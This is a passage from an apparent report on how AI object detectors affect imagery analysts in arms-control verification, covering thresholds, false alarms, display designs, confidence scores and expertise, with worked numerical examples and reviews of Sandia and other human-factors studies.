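An overall score can hide this loss. In an invented example, a state has 90 launchers on open concrete and ten under trees. The detector marks 96% of the first group and 36% of the second, or 90% overall. Under overlay review, the office finds 94% of all the launchers but only 69% of those under trees, fewer than its analysts would have found without the detector. Anyone who looked only at the total would judge the detector a success. A state that wanted to hide launchers from the detector would put more of them under trees.

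The 47% break-even point is uncertain. Moving the 52% up or down by its standard error of six points gives a break-even point between 39% and 53%. Other groups in the Sandia experiments give a wider range. Users of the 80% accurate detector found 67% of the unmarked Ts, which would lower the break-even point to 22%. One group of less carefully selected workers found only 26%, which would raise it to 66%.

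The calculation also compares two different groups, since the 74% comes from ordinary Mechanical Turk workers and the 52% from "masters". Masters without a detector might well have found more than 74%. If they had found 80%, for instance, the break-even point would be about 60%. It is therefore safer to conclude that a break-even point exists than to say exactly where it is, because there is one whenever people with a detector find fewer of the unmarked targets than they would without it.

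Analysts may also compensate for the detector's weaknesses. Someone who knows that it is poor at finding launchers under trees can search the woods more carefully, which raises *u* for those launchers. To identify such weaknesses, an office would have to measure the detector's performance separately for each kind of object and set of conditions, preferably before deciding which images analysts will stop reviewing.

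### Ten sites among 100,000 tiles

The formula leaves out false alarms, which matter far more when targets are rare. Detection software usually cuts a large satellite scene into small squares called tiles. Suppose an office runs a detector on 100,000 tiles, ten of which contain a prohibited site. The detector marks 90% of the tiles with a site and 1% of the tiles without one. It finds nine sites and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Only one mark in 112 is correct, even though the detector is right on 99% of the tiles.

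Now suppose the office lowers the threshold, so that the detector marks 98% of the sites and 5% of the other tiles.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sites marked, out of 10 | 9 | 9.8 on average |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 5,000 |
| Marks to check for each real site | 112 | 511 |
| False alarms passed on, if analysts catch 89% | about 110 | about 550 |

By lowering the threshold, the office has gained 0.8 of a site and 4,000 false alarms, or 5,000 false alarms for each extra site. If a check takes two minutes, the analysts need about 34 hours at the higher threshold and 167 at the lower one. Whether the extra 133 hours are worthwhile depends on the site, but they would be for a concealed missile base. Looking at every tile for two minutes would take more than 3,300 hours.

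The last row of the table is more worrying. Users of the 90% accurate detector in the letter search caught 89% of its false alarms. If analysts caught the same proportion, they would pass on about 110 false alarms along with the nine real sites, and about 550 at the lower threshold. Analysts might catch more because they know their subject, or fewer because a tower is harder to identify than a letter. Kunar also found that people searching mammograms raised more false alarms of their own when CAD had wrongly marked something than when it had marked nothing. If each false alarm that analysts accepted led to a follow-up image or a question to the state, the lower threshold would soon use up the agency's budget and much goodwill.

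### The argument for accepting more false alarms

Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues at Sandia nevertheless recommend a low threshold. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, written for an IAEA audience, they advise developers to make detectors more tolerant of false alarms than of misses. They note that unmarked targets are hard to find and that overlooking an object is particularly harmful in safeguards.

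The researchers expect colleagues to deal with the false alarms that get past the first analyst. An analyst who is unsure about a mark will ask a peer, a senior analyst or a specialist in the technology, who can dismiss it, whereas a miss gives nobody a reason to ask. The first analyst also learns from the correction. The researchers give the same advice even for people unfamiliar with the object in question, though both false alarms and misses harmed such people's performance in their tests.

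According to the formula, each extra target that the detector marks rather than misses raises the expected number of finds by *a* − *u*. With the letter-search values, this is 0.99 − 0.52, or nearly half a target. Under triage review it is 0.99, because the analyst has no chance of finding an unmarked target. An office that uses triage review therefore has a stronger reason to lower its threshold, but doing so also adds more work, because each false alarm adds an image that an analyst would not otherwise have had to open.

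The possibility that false alarms keep people alert adds little to the case for accepting more of them. In Sandia's third experiment, people with a 90% accurate detector found more of the Ts it missed when a larger share of its errors were false alarms, and Matzen and colleagues note that they also spent longer on those pictures. But the difference was not statistically significant, and with a detector that marks 90% of the targets, it would raise the total share found by less than two percentage points.

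A weakness of the advice is that false alarms were far less common in the letter search than in the tile example. Even the detector that was right only half the time put 32 of its 72 boxes on a T, so 44% of its marks were correct. At both thresholds in the tile example, fewer than 1% of marks are correct. There is no evidence that people would accept 99% of correct marks under those conditions.

For the same reason, another of the paper's recommendations does not carry over well to rare targets. Gastelum and colleagues suggest that developers aim for reasonable performance and not chase small improvements beyond that, because even a mediocre detector helped people find Ts. But raising accuracy on tiles without a site from 99% to 99.9% would cut false alarms from 1,000 to 100, which can determine whether the detector is usable.

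Gastelum and colleagues say they don't want so many false alarms that people start to ignore the detector, and that the rarity of targets will affect how it performs. They don't specify how many false alarms would be too many.

### When most alarms are false

Engineers faced the same choice with alarms long before AI detectors existed. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers of alarms for safety-related work usually follow a "fail-safe approach", setting the threshold very low to miss as few critical events as possible. As a result, most alarms are false. People then trust the alarms less and respond to them later or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

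Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested how much harm an alarm's errors do. In their experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge. Reading the gauge took some mental arithmetic, and the students had to press a key when the value left its safe range, which happened on half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and one had a perfect alarm. The other two groups had alarms that were right on 60% of the trials. One of these alarms never missed a failure but raised 32 false alarms, while the other raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

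False alarms did more harm than misses. When the alarm was right, students who were used to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.37 seconds for those whose alarm missed failures but never gave false alarms. Students with no alarm took 0.91 seconds on the same trials. The group with false alarms was also worse than the unaided group at telling failures from normal readings, so these students would have done better without the alarm. They also did worse at the joystick task, even while the alarm was silent and they had no need to look at the gauge.

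People could recover from a miss more easily in this experiment than in the letter search, which would explain why the result seems to contradict the Sandia advice. Students had only one gauge to watch, and those whose alarm missed most of the failures still caught 95% of the failures it missed. In the formula, *u* was therefore 0.95, compared with 0.52 in the letter search. When false alarms were common, students accepted 93% of the correct alarms. They were about as likely to spot a failure without an alarm, so an extra alarm would not have helped. For an analyst, searching a wide scene for a hidden launcher is much more like the letter search.

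The delay also matters less for treaty work. Dixon and colleagues think the students were slow because they checked the gauge before agreeing with the alarm. A drone pilot may not have time for this, but an imagery analyst should check a mark before accepting it. The drop in accepted alarms, from 100% in the group with misses to 93% in the group with false alarms, is a greater concern.

Even a drop of that size could cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. In the tile example, analysts accept 99% of the correct marks at the higher threshold. If the lower threshold makes them more dismissive, the extra marked sites are of no benefit under triage review once acceptance falls below about 91%. Under overlay review, the cutoff is about 95%, because analysts find some of the unmarked sites anyway. The students' 93% lies between the two, and they were responding to alarms that were right more than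 half the time. There is no reason to expect analysts to be more accepting than the students when 510 out of 511 marks are wrong.

Other experiments also found that false alarms change people's behaviour, but their results differ on how much and in what way. Researchers distinguish between compliance, which means acting on an alarm, and reliance in a narrow sense, which means assuming all is well when there is no alarm. According to Dixon and colleagues, an earlier drone simulation by Dixon and Wickens suggested that misses reduce only reliance while false alarms reduce both, though it had too little statistical power to settle the matter. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where people looked in a similar simulation, comparing two aids that were right 60% of the time, one with a low alarm threshold and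 one with a high threshold. Frequent false alarms drew people's eyes to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

In *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Rice and Hunt (2009) used a task closer to image analysis. Participants judged whether each image in a series contained an enemy target, after seeing an aid's recommendation. Rice and Hunt concluded that trust in such an aid involves more than one process, because false alarms and misses affect people differently. An analyst might therefore become sceptical of a detector's marks but still assume that unmarked images are empty, which would be the worst combination for finding a launcher the detector missed.

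*No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* reports more reassuring results. In a simulated baggage search, people responded to targets faster with an aid that tended to miss things than with one that tended to raise false alarms. Overall, though, neither speed nor accuracy showed that false alarms generally do more harm than misses. Research on drivers is also mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people ignored the warnings once some were false alarms, whether or not the system was fairly reliable. But the paper cites simulator studies in which drivers followed warnings about equally often at different false alarm rates. In one study false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

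Sandia's slides *Characterizing Human Performance* describe a "no threat" bias that analysts develop when false alarms are common, which researchers have seen in the laboratory but seldom studied in real workplaces. The slides also describe the opposite problem, in which people who see an alarm only for an actual attack may never see one in their career and so get no practice at responding.

On balance, the Sandia advice is right about which way to move the threshold when targets are hard to find, but it doesn't specify how far. The evidence about harm from false alarms comes mostly from students who had seconds to respond while also doing another task. Treaty analysts have more time and can ask a colleague, so they can probably tolerate more false alarms than the students could, though how many more is unknown. An office could lower its threshold in steps and measure at each step what share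 of the detector's correct marks its analysts still accept. If that share falls faster than the detector's misses do, the threshold is too low.

### Letting the machine look first

Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, wants to go further and make triage standard practice. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) argues for "machine-first detection", in which software searches all imagery first. People would scan images themselves only when a case required it, and would have to justify doing so. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, hosts the paper on its website, but it is her personal work, not the organisation's position.

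Her main argument is that sensors now produce more imagery in a day than the whole Cold War system processed in a year, and no workforce can keep up. An analyst who scans images by hand therefore spends time on work that software does faster and more consistently, and has less time to work out what an object means. In her account, Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to detect objects in drone video, succeeded because it took over one narrow task inside an existing operation. She blames the slow adoption since then on institutions, which still judge analysts by their personal expertise and have no rules for handling a model's errors.

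The volume argument is a good one. If nobody would otherwise look at the images, even a mediocre detector is an improvement. The detector marked 36% of the launchers under trees, so triage review would find about that share. An office without a detector would have to search nearly half of all its images at random to find as many, which is probably not feasible for a whole country.

Pierson is writing about intelligence and war, however, where a late answer may be useless. She observes that China's advantage in tracking ships comes from constant monitoring and early warning, and does not require it to classify every vessel correctly. In verification, speed matters less than it does in war, and inspectors have a greater need to know what they have overlooked. When an inspectorate reports that it found no undeclared launchers, other governments will want to know how thoroughly it looked. Under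 triage review, it can only answer that nothing the detector selected turned out to be a launcher. The value of that answer depends on how many launchers the detector misses, and Pierson's paper gives no miss rates.

She compares her proposal to radiology, where she says the most effective systems let machines search first while doctors remain responsible for the diagnosis. But in the mammography experiments that found people overlooking unmarked cancers, the readers looked at every image. Those experiments therefore tested overlay review and do not support leaving unmarked images unread. The readers' failures would be a reason to do that only if an office had concluded that its analysts' own search was worthless.

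Pierson recognises that a detector can go out of date as an adversary changes its equipment and camouflage. She proposes retraining it continually with plenty of unusual examples, but triage review makes those examples harder to obtain. If the detector misses a new kind of launcher, it doesn't select the image, so no analyst sees the launcher and nobody adds it to the training data. The office would learn of the launcher only from another source or from an audit of the unmarked images.

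Reversing her rule about who has to justify what would be safer, at least for images that analysts have time to read. Before stopping analysts from searching for a given kind of object themselves, an office would have to show that the detector marks that kind of object often enough in the conditions at hand. In the letter-search illustration, "often enough" means about 75% of the time.

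## Designing how the AI's output is shown

Once an office has set the detection threshold and decided which images analysts will see, a designer has to choose how to display the detector's list of places and scores. The list can appear as boxes, colours, percentages or sentences, either before or after the analyst has studied the image.

Most of these choices affect how well people judge the AI's marks, but few help people find unmarked targets, because that requires searching the whole image. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, in *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools*, report that the IAEA's Department of Safeguards has declared zero tolerance for such misses by some machine learning tools.

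### Boxes, heat maps and sentences

Early in their project, the Sandia researchers compared several ways of showing a simulated detector's output (Gastelum, 2020). Participants again searched for a T among similar letters. The output appeared either on the picture, as a box, a coloured heat map or a mask that shaded the suspected letter, or beside it, as a histogram or a sentence such as "The target is in the top left quadrant". For comparison, participants also searched pictures with no aid.

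| What the simulated detector did | Correct answers, without and with the aid | Time to a correct answer, without and with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the T | 74%, over 90% | 4.3 s, under 2.9 s |
| Rightly marked nothing | 91%, 91% | 5.85 s, 6.0 s |
| Marked a wrong letter, no T in the picture | about the same | 5.85 s, 6.2 s |
| Missed the T | 74%, 75% | about the same |
| Marked a wrong letter and missed the T | 71%, 68% | 4.3 s, 4.9 s |

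Showing the AI's output on the image improved accuracy and speed more than showing it beside the image, presumably because a person given a sentence or a histogram still has to find the relevant spot. The slides report this advantage for on-image formats in general and do not claim that boxes work better than heat maps or masks.

Almost all the benefit came from Ts that the detector marked correctly. When the detector was wrong, people did no better than without it, and slightly worse when a mark on the wrong letter drew them away from a T elsewhere. The slides don't give the number of participants, so a difference of three percentage points is weak evidence.

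People in this experiment found 75% of the Ts that the detector missed, as many as they found unaided. Users of the 80% and 90% accurate detectors in the later experiment found fewer. The early detector performed poorly, and its obvious errors, rather than the format of the marks, may have kept people searching.

When the detector correctly found no target, only the sentence format showed anything, and the other formats left the picture blank. On a real analyst's screen, a blank area could mean that the detector searched it and found nothing, or that cloud kept the detector from searching it. The analyst has much more reason to look at an area covered by cloud, so the software should at least show the two differently.

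Precise placement of the boxes seems to matter less. In *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert had people count objects in images with the help of boxes. Badly placed boxes had no significant effect on people's accuracy or trust, while missing and false boxes affected both. Developers of a tool for counting bombers would therefore do better to reduce misses and false alarms than to make the boxes fit tightly. Tight boxes might still help when the analyst has to examine a small part of the object, such as the fin that distinguishes a nuclear-capable B-52.

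### Showing the weaker candidates

A box is an all-or-nothing cue. If the threshold is 0.5, a candidate with a score of 0.49 gets no box, just like empty ground. A graded cue shows the score, for instance as a colour that gets stronger as the score rises, so an analyst can see candidates that fell just short of the threshold.

*Analog Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) information can be more effective than binary marks* (Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe, 2017) compares graded cues with all-or-nothing marks. Participants with no expertise in reading medical images searched artificial displays with a simulated CAD system. They generally performed better with graded cues, and the advantage was similar whether targets were common or rare. The similar advantage for rare targets is encouraging for treaty work, but the artificial displays contained none of the roads, roofs and shadows that would produce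 weak cues all over a satellite image.

The formula from the letter search, which gave about 94% for a detector that marks 90% of the targets with boxes, suggests how much graded cues could add. Suppose that a graded display puts a faint cue on half of the targets that would otherwise have no mark, and that analysts find 80% of those. If they still find 52% of the targets without any cue, the total rises to

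0.90 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.52

or nearly 96%. But analysts may take areas without even a faint cue to be safe. If they find less than about 24% of the targets there, the graded display does worse than the boxes. The 80% is an assumption, so these figures show only that the gain is small and that a change in people's search habits could cancel it.

Graded cues also can't reveal a target that the detector scored near zero, such as a launcher under a kind of camouflage net it never learned to recognise. So they help most with targets the detector almost flagged, such as a bomber half in shadow, and least with new equipment or deliberate concealment.

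### Confidence scores

Many systems print a score, labeled as the detector's confidence, next to each box on the image. This helps an analyst decide which boxes to check most carefully, provided that boxes with low scores are more likely to be wrong.

*Evaluating the Impact of Algorithm Confidence Ratings on Human Decision Making*, a Sandia study by Jones, Trumbo and colleagues, compared a visual search aid that gave appropriate confidence values with four others: one gave random values, one gave none, one was biased towards overconfidence and one towards underconfidence. The researchers concluded that random values probably harm performance. An office that hasn't checked whether its detector's confidence scores track its errors may therefore be better off hiding the scores.

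Even an accurate low confidence score may not stop people from accepting a wrong answer. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) gave 175 adults machine learning recommendations on tasks that people find difficult, such as comparing the sizes of large crowds. Participants, including those who knew a lot about machine learning, followed wrong recommendations even when they had information that the system's confidence was low.

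Other experiments suggest that people use a model's confidence ratings when they are simple to read and closely tied to errors. In *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, Meyers, Murry and colleagues had 130 Mechanical Turk workers correct a model that sorted pictures of cats and dogs. In each of ten rounds, the workers saw 15 pictures for 15 seconds, and the model got about three wrong. A green border meant a confidence of at least 80%, and a yellow border meant less. One group worked with an ordinary model, which gave high confidence whether it was right or wrong. The other worked with a "calibrated" model, whose confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

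When participants described the experience in their own words, those with the calibrated model said far more often that it was accurate when it was confident, and less often called it unreliable. One estimated that green was right, and yellow wrong, about 95% of the time. These comments are opinions, not measures of performance, but related work by Alarcon, Harris and colleagues found that people were more accurate and made decisions faster with calibrated models than with ordinary ones.

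Harris, Capiola and colleagues, in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, then tested whether it matters which kind of picture the model has low confidence in. They analysed data from 130 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 18 seconds to correct each set of 15 pictures and lost 25 cents of their bonus for every error that remained. Every set contained five wrong labels, all with yellow borders. One group had to correct cats labelled as dogs or the reverse, while the other had to correct the labels on squirrels and other small animals that the model had never learned to classify.

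| | Errors on cats and dogs | Errors on other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, out of 5 | 4.57 | 4.25 |
| Average time per correction | 9.6 s | 9.1 s |
| Stated understanding of how the model works (1–5) | 2.85 | 3.18 |
| Stated willingness to rely on the model (1–7) | 3.51 | 3.60 |

People who saw the errors on other animals worked faster and felt they understood the model better, but they corrected fewer errors. Their willingness to rely on the model did not differ significantly. Harris and colleagues suggest that these participants may have become complacent because the model flagged every unfamiliar animal, but warn that the difference in accuracy was small and could be spurious. Either way, the experiment illustrates why a questionnaire can't replace a count of the errors people catch.

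The experiment was also easier than working with a real detector would be, because every error had a yellow border. Some participants said they concentrated on the yellow images and left the green ones to the model. This didn't cause them to miss any errors in the experiment, but with a detector that is sometimes wrong when its confidence is high, they would have missed those errors.

### When a detector is confident about something new

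Such errors are common when a model is given something unlike its training data. Harris and colleagues explain that ordinary classification models rest on a "closed-world" assumption that the training data contained every kind of thing the model will be given. A model trained only on cats and dogs has to classify a squirrel as one or the other, and often does so with high confidence.

The arithmetic behind many such models shows why. The model first computes a raw score for each kind of object it knows. It then converts these into shares that add up to 100%, using

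share of A = *e*^(score of A) / (*e*^(score of A) + *e*^(score of B))

Suppose a model can classify aircraft only as bombers or transports. For a clear picture of a bomber, it computes raw scores of 6 for "bomber" and 3 for "transport", which the formula converts to a 95% share for "bomber". For a new type of drone that resembles neither, the raw scores are only 1 and −2. But the shares depend only on the difference between the scores, which is still 3, so the screen again shows "bomber, 95%".

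Engineers can reduce this problem by including unfamiliar objects in the training and teaching the model to give them low confidence, as developers did for the calibrated models in the cat and dog studies. But they have to guess which kinds of unfamiliar objects the model will encounter. A model trained to give squirrels low confidence may still identify a wooden decoy as a bomber with high confidence.

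A score can also mislead about familiar objects if targets are rarer in practice than in testing. Suppose developers test a detector on tiles, half of which contain a prohibited site, and find that marks with a score of 90% are right nine times out of ten, which is odds of nine to one. In the earlier example, only ten of 100,000 tiles contained a site, so the odds fall by a factor of about 10,000. If the tiles are otherwise similar, a mark with the same score is right about once in 1,100 times. An analyst who reads the score as a 90% chance that the site is real will greatly overestimate that chance, even though the detector works just as it did in the test. The screen could instead show how often marks with that score were right in the office's own past work.

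How a designer displays the number also matters. In her slides *When Does Seeing Become Believing?*, Matzen (2022) describes an experiment in which people saw the chance that a wildfire would burn down their imaginary house, then decided whether to evacuate, with real money at stake. More people evacuated when they saw the chance as a set of small icons than when they saw it in numbers. Little houses had a stronger effect than plain squares, and icons in random order had a stronger effect than those in neat rows.

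The wildfire task involved no image analysis, but analysts might likewise follow up on a mark more often if it is shown with a coloured bar instead of the figure "60%". Changing the display would then have much the same effect as lowering the threshold, without anyone having decided to lower it.

The main limitation of confidence scores for catching misses is that the software scores only what it marks, so a missed target has no score. A warning about the whole image could fill this gap. If the software measured how far a scene differed from its training images, it could warn the analyst that those images included little snow-covered forest and that a lack of marks was therefore weak evidence that no targets were present. Such a warning, similar to the one *AegisBench* recommends, would prompt the analyst to search the image.

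### Explanations

An explanation shows why the software reached its answer, for instance by highlighting the parts of the image that most affected the score or displaying similar images from its training data. Developers hope that an analyst who sees a bad reason will reject the answer.

*How do visual explanations foster end users' appropriate trust in machine learning?* (2020) tested explanations in person with 33 people, who saw relevant training examples alongside a classifier's answer. Every version of the explanation improved trust, and the study concluded that people who had an explanation trusted the classifier appropriately. But Suresh and colleagues found that four types of information about a system all increased people's trust in its recommendations. Some of those recommendations were wrong, so greater trust in all of them was not necessarily calibrated.

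Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a plausible reason for such mixed results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, so an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. In five experiments with 731 participants, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how much people overrelied on the AI.

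This suggests judging an explanation on an analyst's screen by how much work it saves when the analyst checks the AI's output. Suppose the detector labels an aircraft a nuclear-capable B-52. If the software highlights the pixels that most affected the score, the analyst still has to identify the aircraft. If it enlarges the place where the fin should be and puts reference pictures of both versions beside it, the analyst can compare them in seconds. The enlarged view also makes it obvious when the image is too blurred to show the fin, whereas highlighted pixels could make a guess look well founded.

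Both displays start from a mark, though, and an ordinary explanation doesn't show the analyst where to look for an unmarked target. To reduce misses, the software would have to make searching easier. At an airfield, it could show a close-up of every parking stand where it found no bomber. Forty close-ups are quicker to look through than a whole airfield, and the analyst would judge one small picture at a time, which people in the letter search did well. This approach requires knowing every place a target could be, so it would work better for bombers than for mobile launchers in a forest. It would also need testing, because people might flip through the close-ups too quickly if nearly all the stands were empty.

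Gastelum and colleagues at Sandia also list the quality of explanations among their research topics, but none of the three main conclusions in their paper for the IAEA is about explanations. This is a reason not to assume that adding explanations will help.

Professionals can also be more confident in a wrong answer that the software supports than in a right one that it doesn't. Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, studied people who review documents for classified information as their job. With an interactive model, they were more confident when they followed its wrong suggestions than when they correctly disagreed with it. Reviewing text differs from reading images, but imagery analysts also state how confident they are in their findings. If they behave in the same way, colleagues who read their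 reports will see the highest confidence attached to some of the detector's errors.

### Judging the image before seeing the marks

A designer can also hide the AI's marks until the analyst has searched the image and recorded a judgement. Psychologists call this kind of measure "cognitive forcing" because it makes people think about a problem before they can adopt someone else's answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of showing an AI's suggestions in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to choose ingredient replacements that would reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. In one design, people decided first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than showing the suggestion with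 an explanation did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

In image analysis, the method's main attraction is that it could restore the unaided search, which found 74% of the Ts in the letter experiments. If analysts searched that well before they saw the marks, they and the detector would together find

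0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.74

or between 96% and 97% of the targets, compared with 94% when the marks appear at once. The gain is larger where the detector is weak. In the example of launchers under trees, the share found would rise from 69% to 83%, which is more than unaided analysts would find. Searching first thus removes the danger that the detector makes its users worse than they would be alone.

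That conclusion holds only if analysts search properly even though they know help is coming, and don't delete a correct finding because the detector failed to mark it. Software can help with the second condition by recording the analyst's initial judgement and prompting for a reason if the analyst withdraws it. The first condition is harder to enforce because an analyst can quickly submit an empty initial judgement.

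In the October 2026 mammography study, radiologists read the images before they saw the AI's marks. They added lesions after seeing the marks, which shows that marks can still help after an independent reading. The study does not show how many more of the AI's misses the radiologists found because they had read the images first.

Analysts who search an image before seeing the detector's marks would lose the time that the marks were supposed to save, and would then need a little longer to look at the marks. In Sandia's comparison of formats, a correct mark reduced the time to find a T from 4.3 seconds to less than 2.9. For the 100,000 tiles in the earlier example, searching first would take more than 3,300 hours instead of 34, which is not feasible. Searching first is much more realistic for the eight or so images that the IAEA buys each day, especially as the analyst has to compare each of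 them with older images anyway.

### Radar and infrared images

The experiments described here used letters, photographs, artificial displays or tasks without images, so they provide little evidence about radar and infrared images. Most people can recognise an aircraft in an ordinary optical image. In a radar image, it may appear as a cluster of bright points. An infrared image shows differences in heat, so an aircraft's appearance can change with the weather and with whether its engines have been running.

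This gives analysts more reason to want automated help but also makes that help harder to check. If an analyst can't tell from the radar image whether the bright points are a bomber or a fuel truck, a false alarm becomes much more persuasive. A box alone therefore provides less protection on a radar image than the letter search suggests.

Showing an optical image of the same place next to the radar image would make the check easier, and so would the follow-up images in Morić and Korda's plan for air bases. An optical image from last week may be good enough for checking a building but not a bomber, which could have arrived or left between the two passes. The screen should therefore show the date and time of both images prominently.

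Rain, snow and growing plants can change the radar signal used to detect disturbed ground, just as trucks can. Where this happens, the absence of an alert may mean only that the radar data were inconclusive. If the map leaves these areas blank, they look the same as undisturbed ground. Shading them would show an inspector that a warehouse road there, for example, still needs another kind of check.

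### Which designs help people find misses

| Design | Judging marks | Finding misses |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image, not beside it | Faster and more accurate when the mark is correct; no better when it is wrong | No improvement in the letter search |
| Graded cues | Better overall performance among non-experts | Plausible for targets just below the threshold |
| Confidence scores on marks | Helpful if low scores go with errors | No, because unmarked targets have no score |
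| Explanations of marks | Helpful if they make a check quicker | Unlikely, unless they also make searching quicker |
| Analyst's judgement first | Reduced overreliance in a nutrition task | Likely if the first search is thorough |
| Warnings about blind or unfamiliar areas | Not their purpose | Plausible, but only if analysts act on them |

Boxes with percentages and explanations, the most familiar features of AI software, mainly help people judge what the AI has marked. An office that is mainly worried about missed targets should focus on having analysts search each image before they see the AI's marks, where time allows, and on showing them which areas the detector could not analyze or had little relevant training for. Both recommendations rest more on reasoning from how people search than on tests with imagery analysts, so an office should count the unmarked targets its analysts find before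 and after changing the display.

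## How experience changes an analyst's response to AI errors

Imagery analysts know their targets much better than the online workers and students in most of the experiments described so far. This should help them reject a wrong mark, at least on an object they know well. Sandia tested this with photographs of cooling towers, and its experts seemed to resist the simulated AI's errors. But wrong suggestions have misled experienced radiologists and document reviewers, so experience doesn't protect people in every task.

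### Experts and novices looking for cooling towers

Gastelum and colleagues showed people ground-level photographs of real structures and asked whether each contained a hyperboloid cooling tower. This is the broad concrete tower with a narrow waist that many people associate with nuclear power stations. Some photographs showed windmills, smokestacks or plumes of steam with no visible source. The researchers added boxes to imitate a detector that was right 80% of the time, and also ran the task without boxes for comparison.

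The first participants came from Mechanical Turk, and the boxes helped them less than they had helped people in the letter search, who did better with boxes both on pictures with a T and on pictures without one. Gastelum, Divis and colleagues (2021), in *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML*, report that with cooling towers, accuracy fell on photographs without a target. They point out that Ts and Ls are fairly easy to tell apart, whereas cooling towers are harder to identify and "could be subjective". Someone who is unsure how a cooling tower differs from a wide chimney will still be unsure after looking inside the box.

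In an apparent exception, Gastelum and colleagues reported that a box on the wrong structure appeared to reduce accuracy less when the photograph also contained a real tower. The scoring may explain this, because participants in this task only had to say whether a tower was present. Anyone who mistook a boxed smokestack for a tower still gave the right answer, so a novice who accepted every box would get a perfect score on these photographs.

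To find out whether a lack of knowledge was to blame, the researchers gave the task to nuclear fuel cycle experts from Sandia, who know the facilities that make, use and reprocess nuclear fuel. Novices gained the most from correct boxes, but they did worse than unaided novices when the output contained either false alarms or misses. The experts did about as well with wrong output as with no aid. They also gained from correct output, even on photographs where the detector had rightly marked nothing.

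That last gain is odd, because an unmarked photograph looks the same with or without a detector. The only new information was that the detector had found nothing, and the experts must have treated this as evidence that no tower was there. If so, they should also have rejected some real towers that the detector missed, at least the doubtful ones. The study found no such harm, perhaps because experts recognise a real tower whatever the detector does, or because the study was too small to detect the harm.

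### How much a few experts can show

Gastelum and colleagues describe the experts as "a small number" and the comparison as a small case study, and they chart the results without stating the size of the differences. A study like this could miss a real effect. Suppose that ten experts each judged eight photographs with the detector's help, all showing a tower it had missed, and eight similar photographs without it. The difference between the two results would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If the detector really lowered the experts' success rate from 74% to 67%, a study of this size would find a statistically significant drop only about one time in six.

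Those two percentages are the letter-search results for people without a detector and for users of the 80% accurate detector on unmarked pictures. Yet in slides from 2022, Gastelum and colleagues say that wrong output didn't hurt performance in the letter search, and that the experts' results with cooling towers were similar. Their chart has a single bar for wrong output on pictures with a target. That bar may include pictures where the detector boxed the wrong object, which people could get right by mistake. If so, it could hide worse performance on pictures where the detector missed the target and marked nothing. The experts' results may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem that wrong output did no harm.

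Besides knowing more, the experts may have tried harder than the novices, because they worked at the laboratory that ran the study, while the novices did the task online for pay. The gap between the two groups of Mechanical Turk workers in the letter search suggests that effort can make a large difference even in a task that requires no expertise.

In the project's final report, *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues found that novices relied on the AI more than experts did on the most difficult photographs. This fits a lack of knowledge better than a lack of effort, because careless participants would have accepted the AI's boxes on easy photographs too.

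Even if the experts' resistance was real, it may not carry over to satellite images. From above, a cooling tower looks like a ring with a shadow, and an engineer who has spent years around cooling towers may never have seen one from that angle. The detector was also wrong one time in five, often enough to remind the experts to check it. Nobody tested them with a detector that was wrong one time in 20, though much of the other research found rarer errors harder to catch. Divis, Howell and colleagues (2022), in *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks*, compare the cooling-tower and letter tasks and conclude that researchers need to test an aid in the specific context where people will use it, especially when the targets are ill-defined.

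### Professionals who followed wrong suggestions

Experience gave much less protection in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), where wrong suggestions misled radiologists at all three levels of experience.

The two results are compatible because the participants answered different kinds of question. A nuclear engineer recognises a boxed smokestack. How suspicious a patch on a mammogram looks is a matter of degree, so a radiologist can often find a reason to accept a category they wouldn't have chosen. Treaty analysts face both kinds of question. They can usually tell whether a circle in the desert is a silo, but deciding whether a new road at a test site means preparations for a test takes much more judgement, so a confident suggestion can influence them more.

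Document reviewers also have to exercise judgement. Stites and colleagues studied technical experts at Sandia who decide whether documents contain classified information by comparing them with an official guide. In the first experiment, 14 of these reviewers read 24 excerpts about a weapon system, each about ten lines long. Half of the excerpts came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none. The reviewers distinguished classified from unclassified text better with correct suggestions than with none, and worse with wrong ones.

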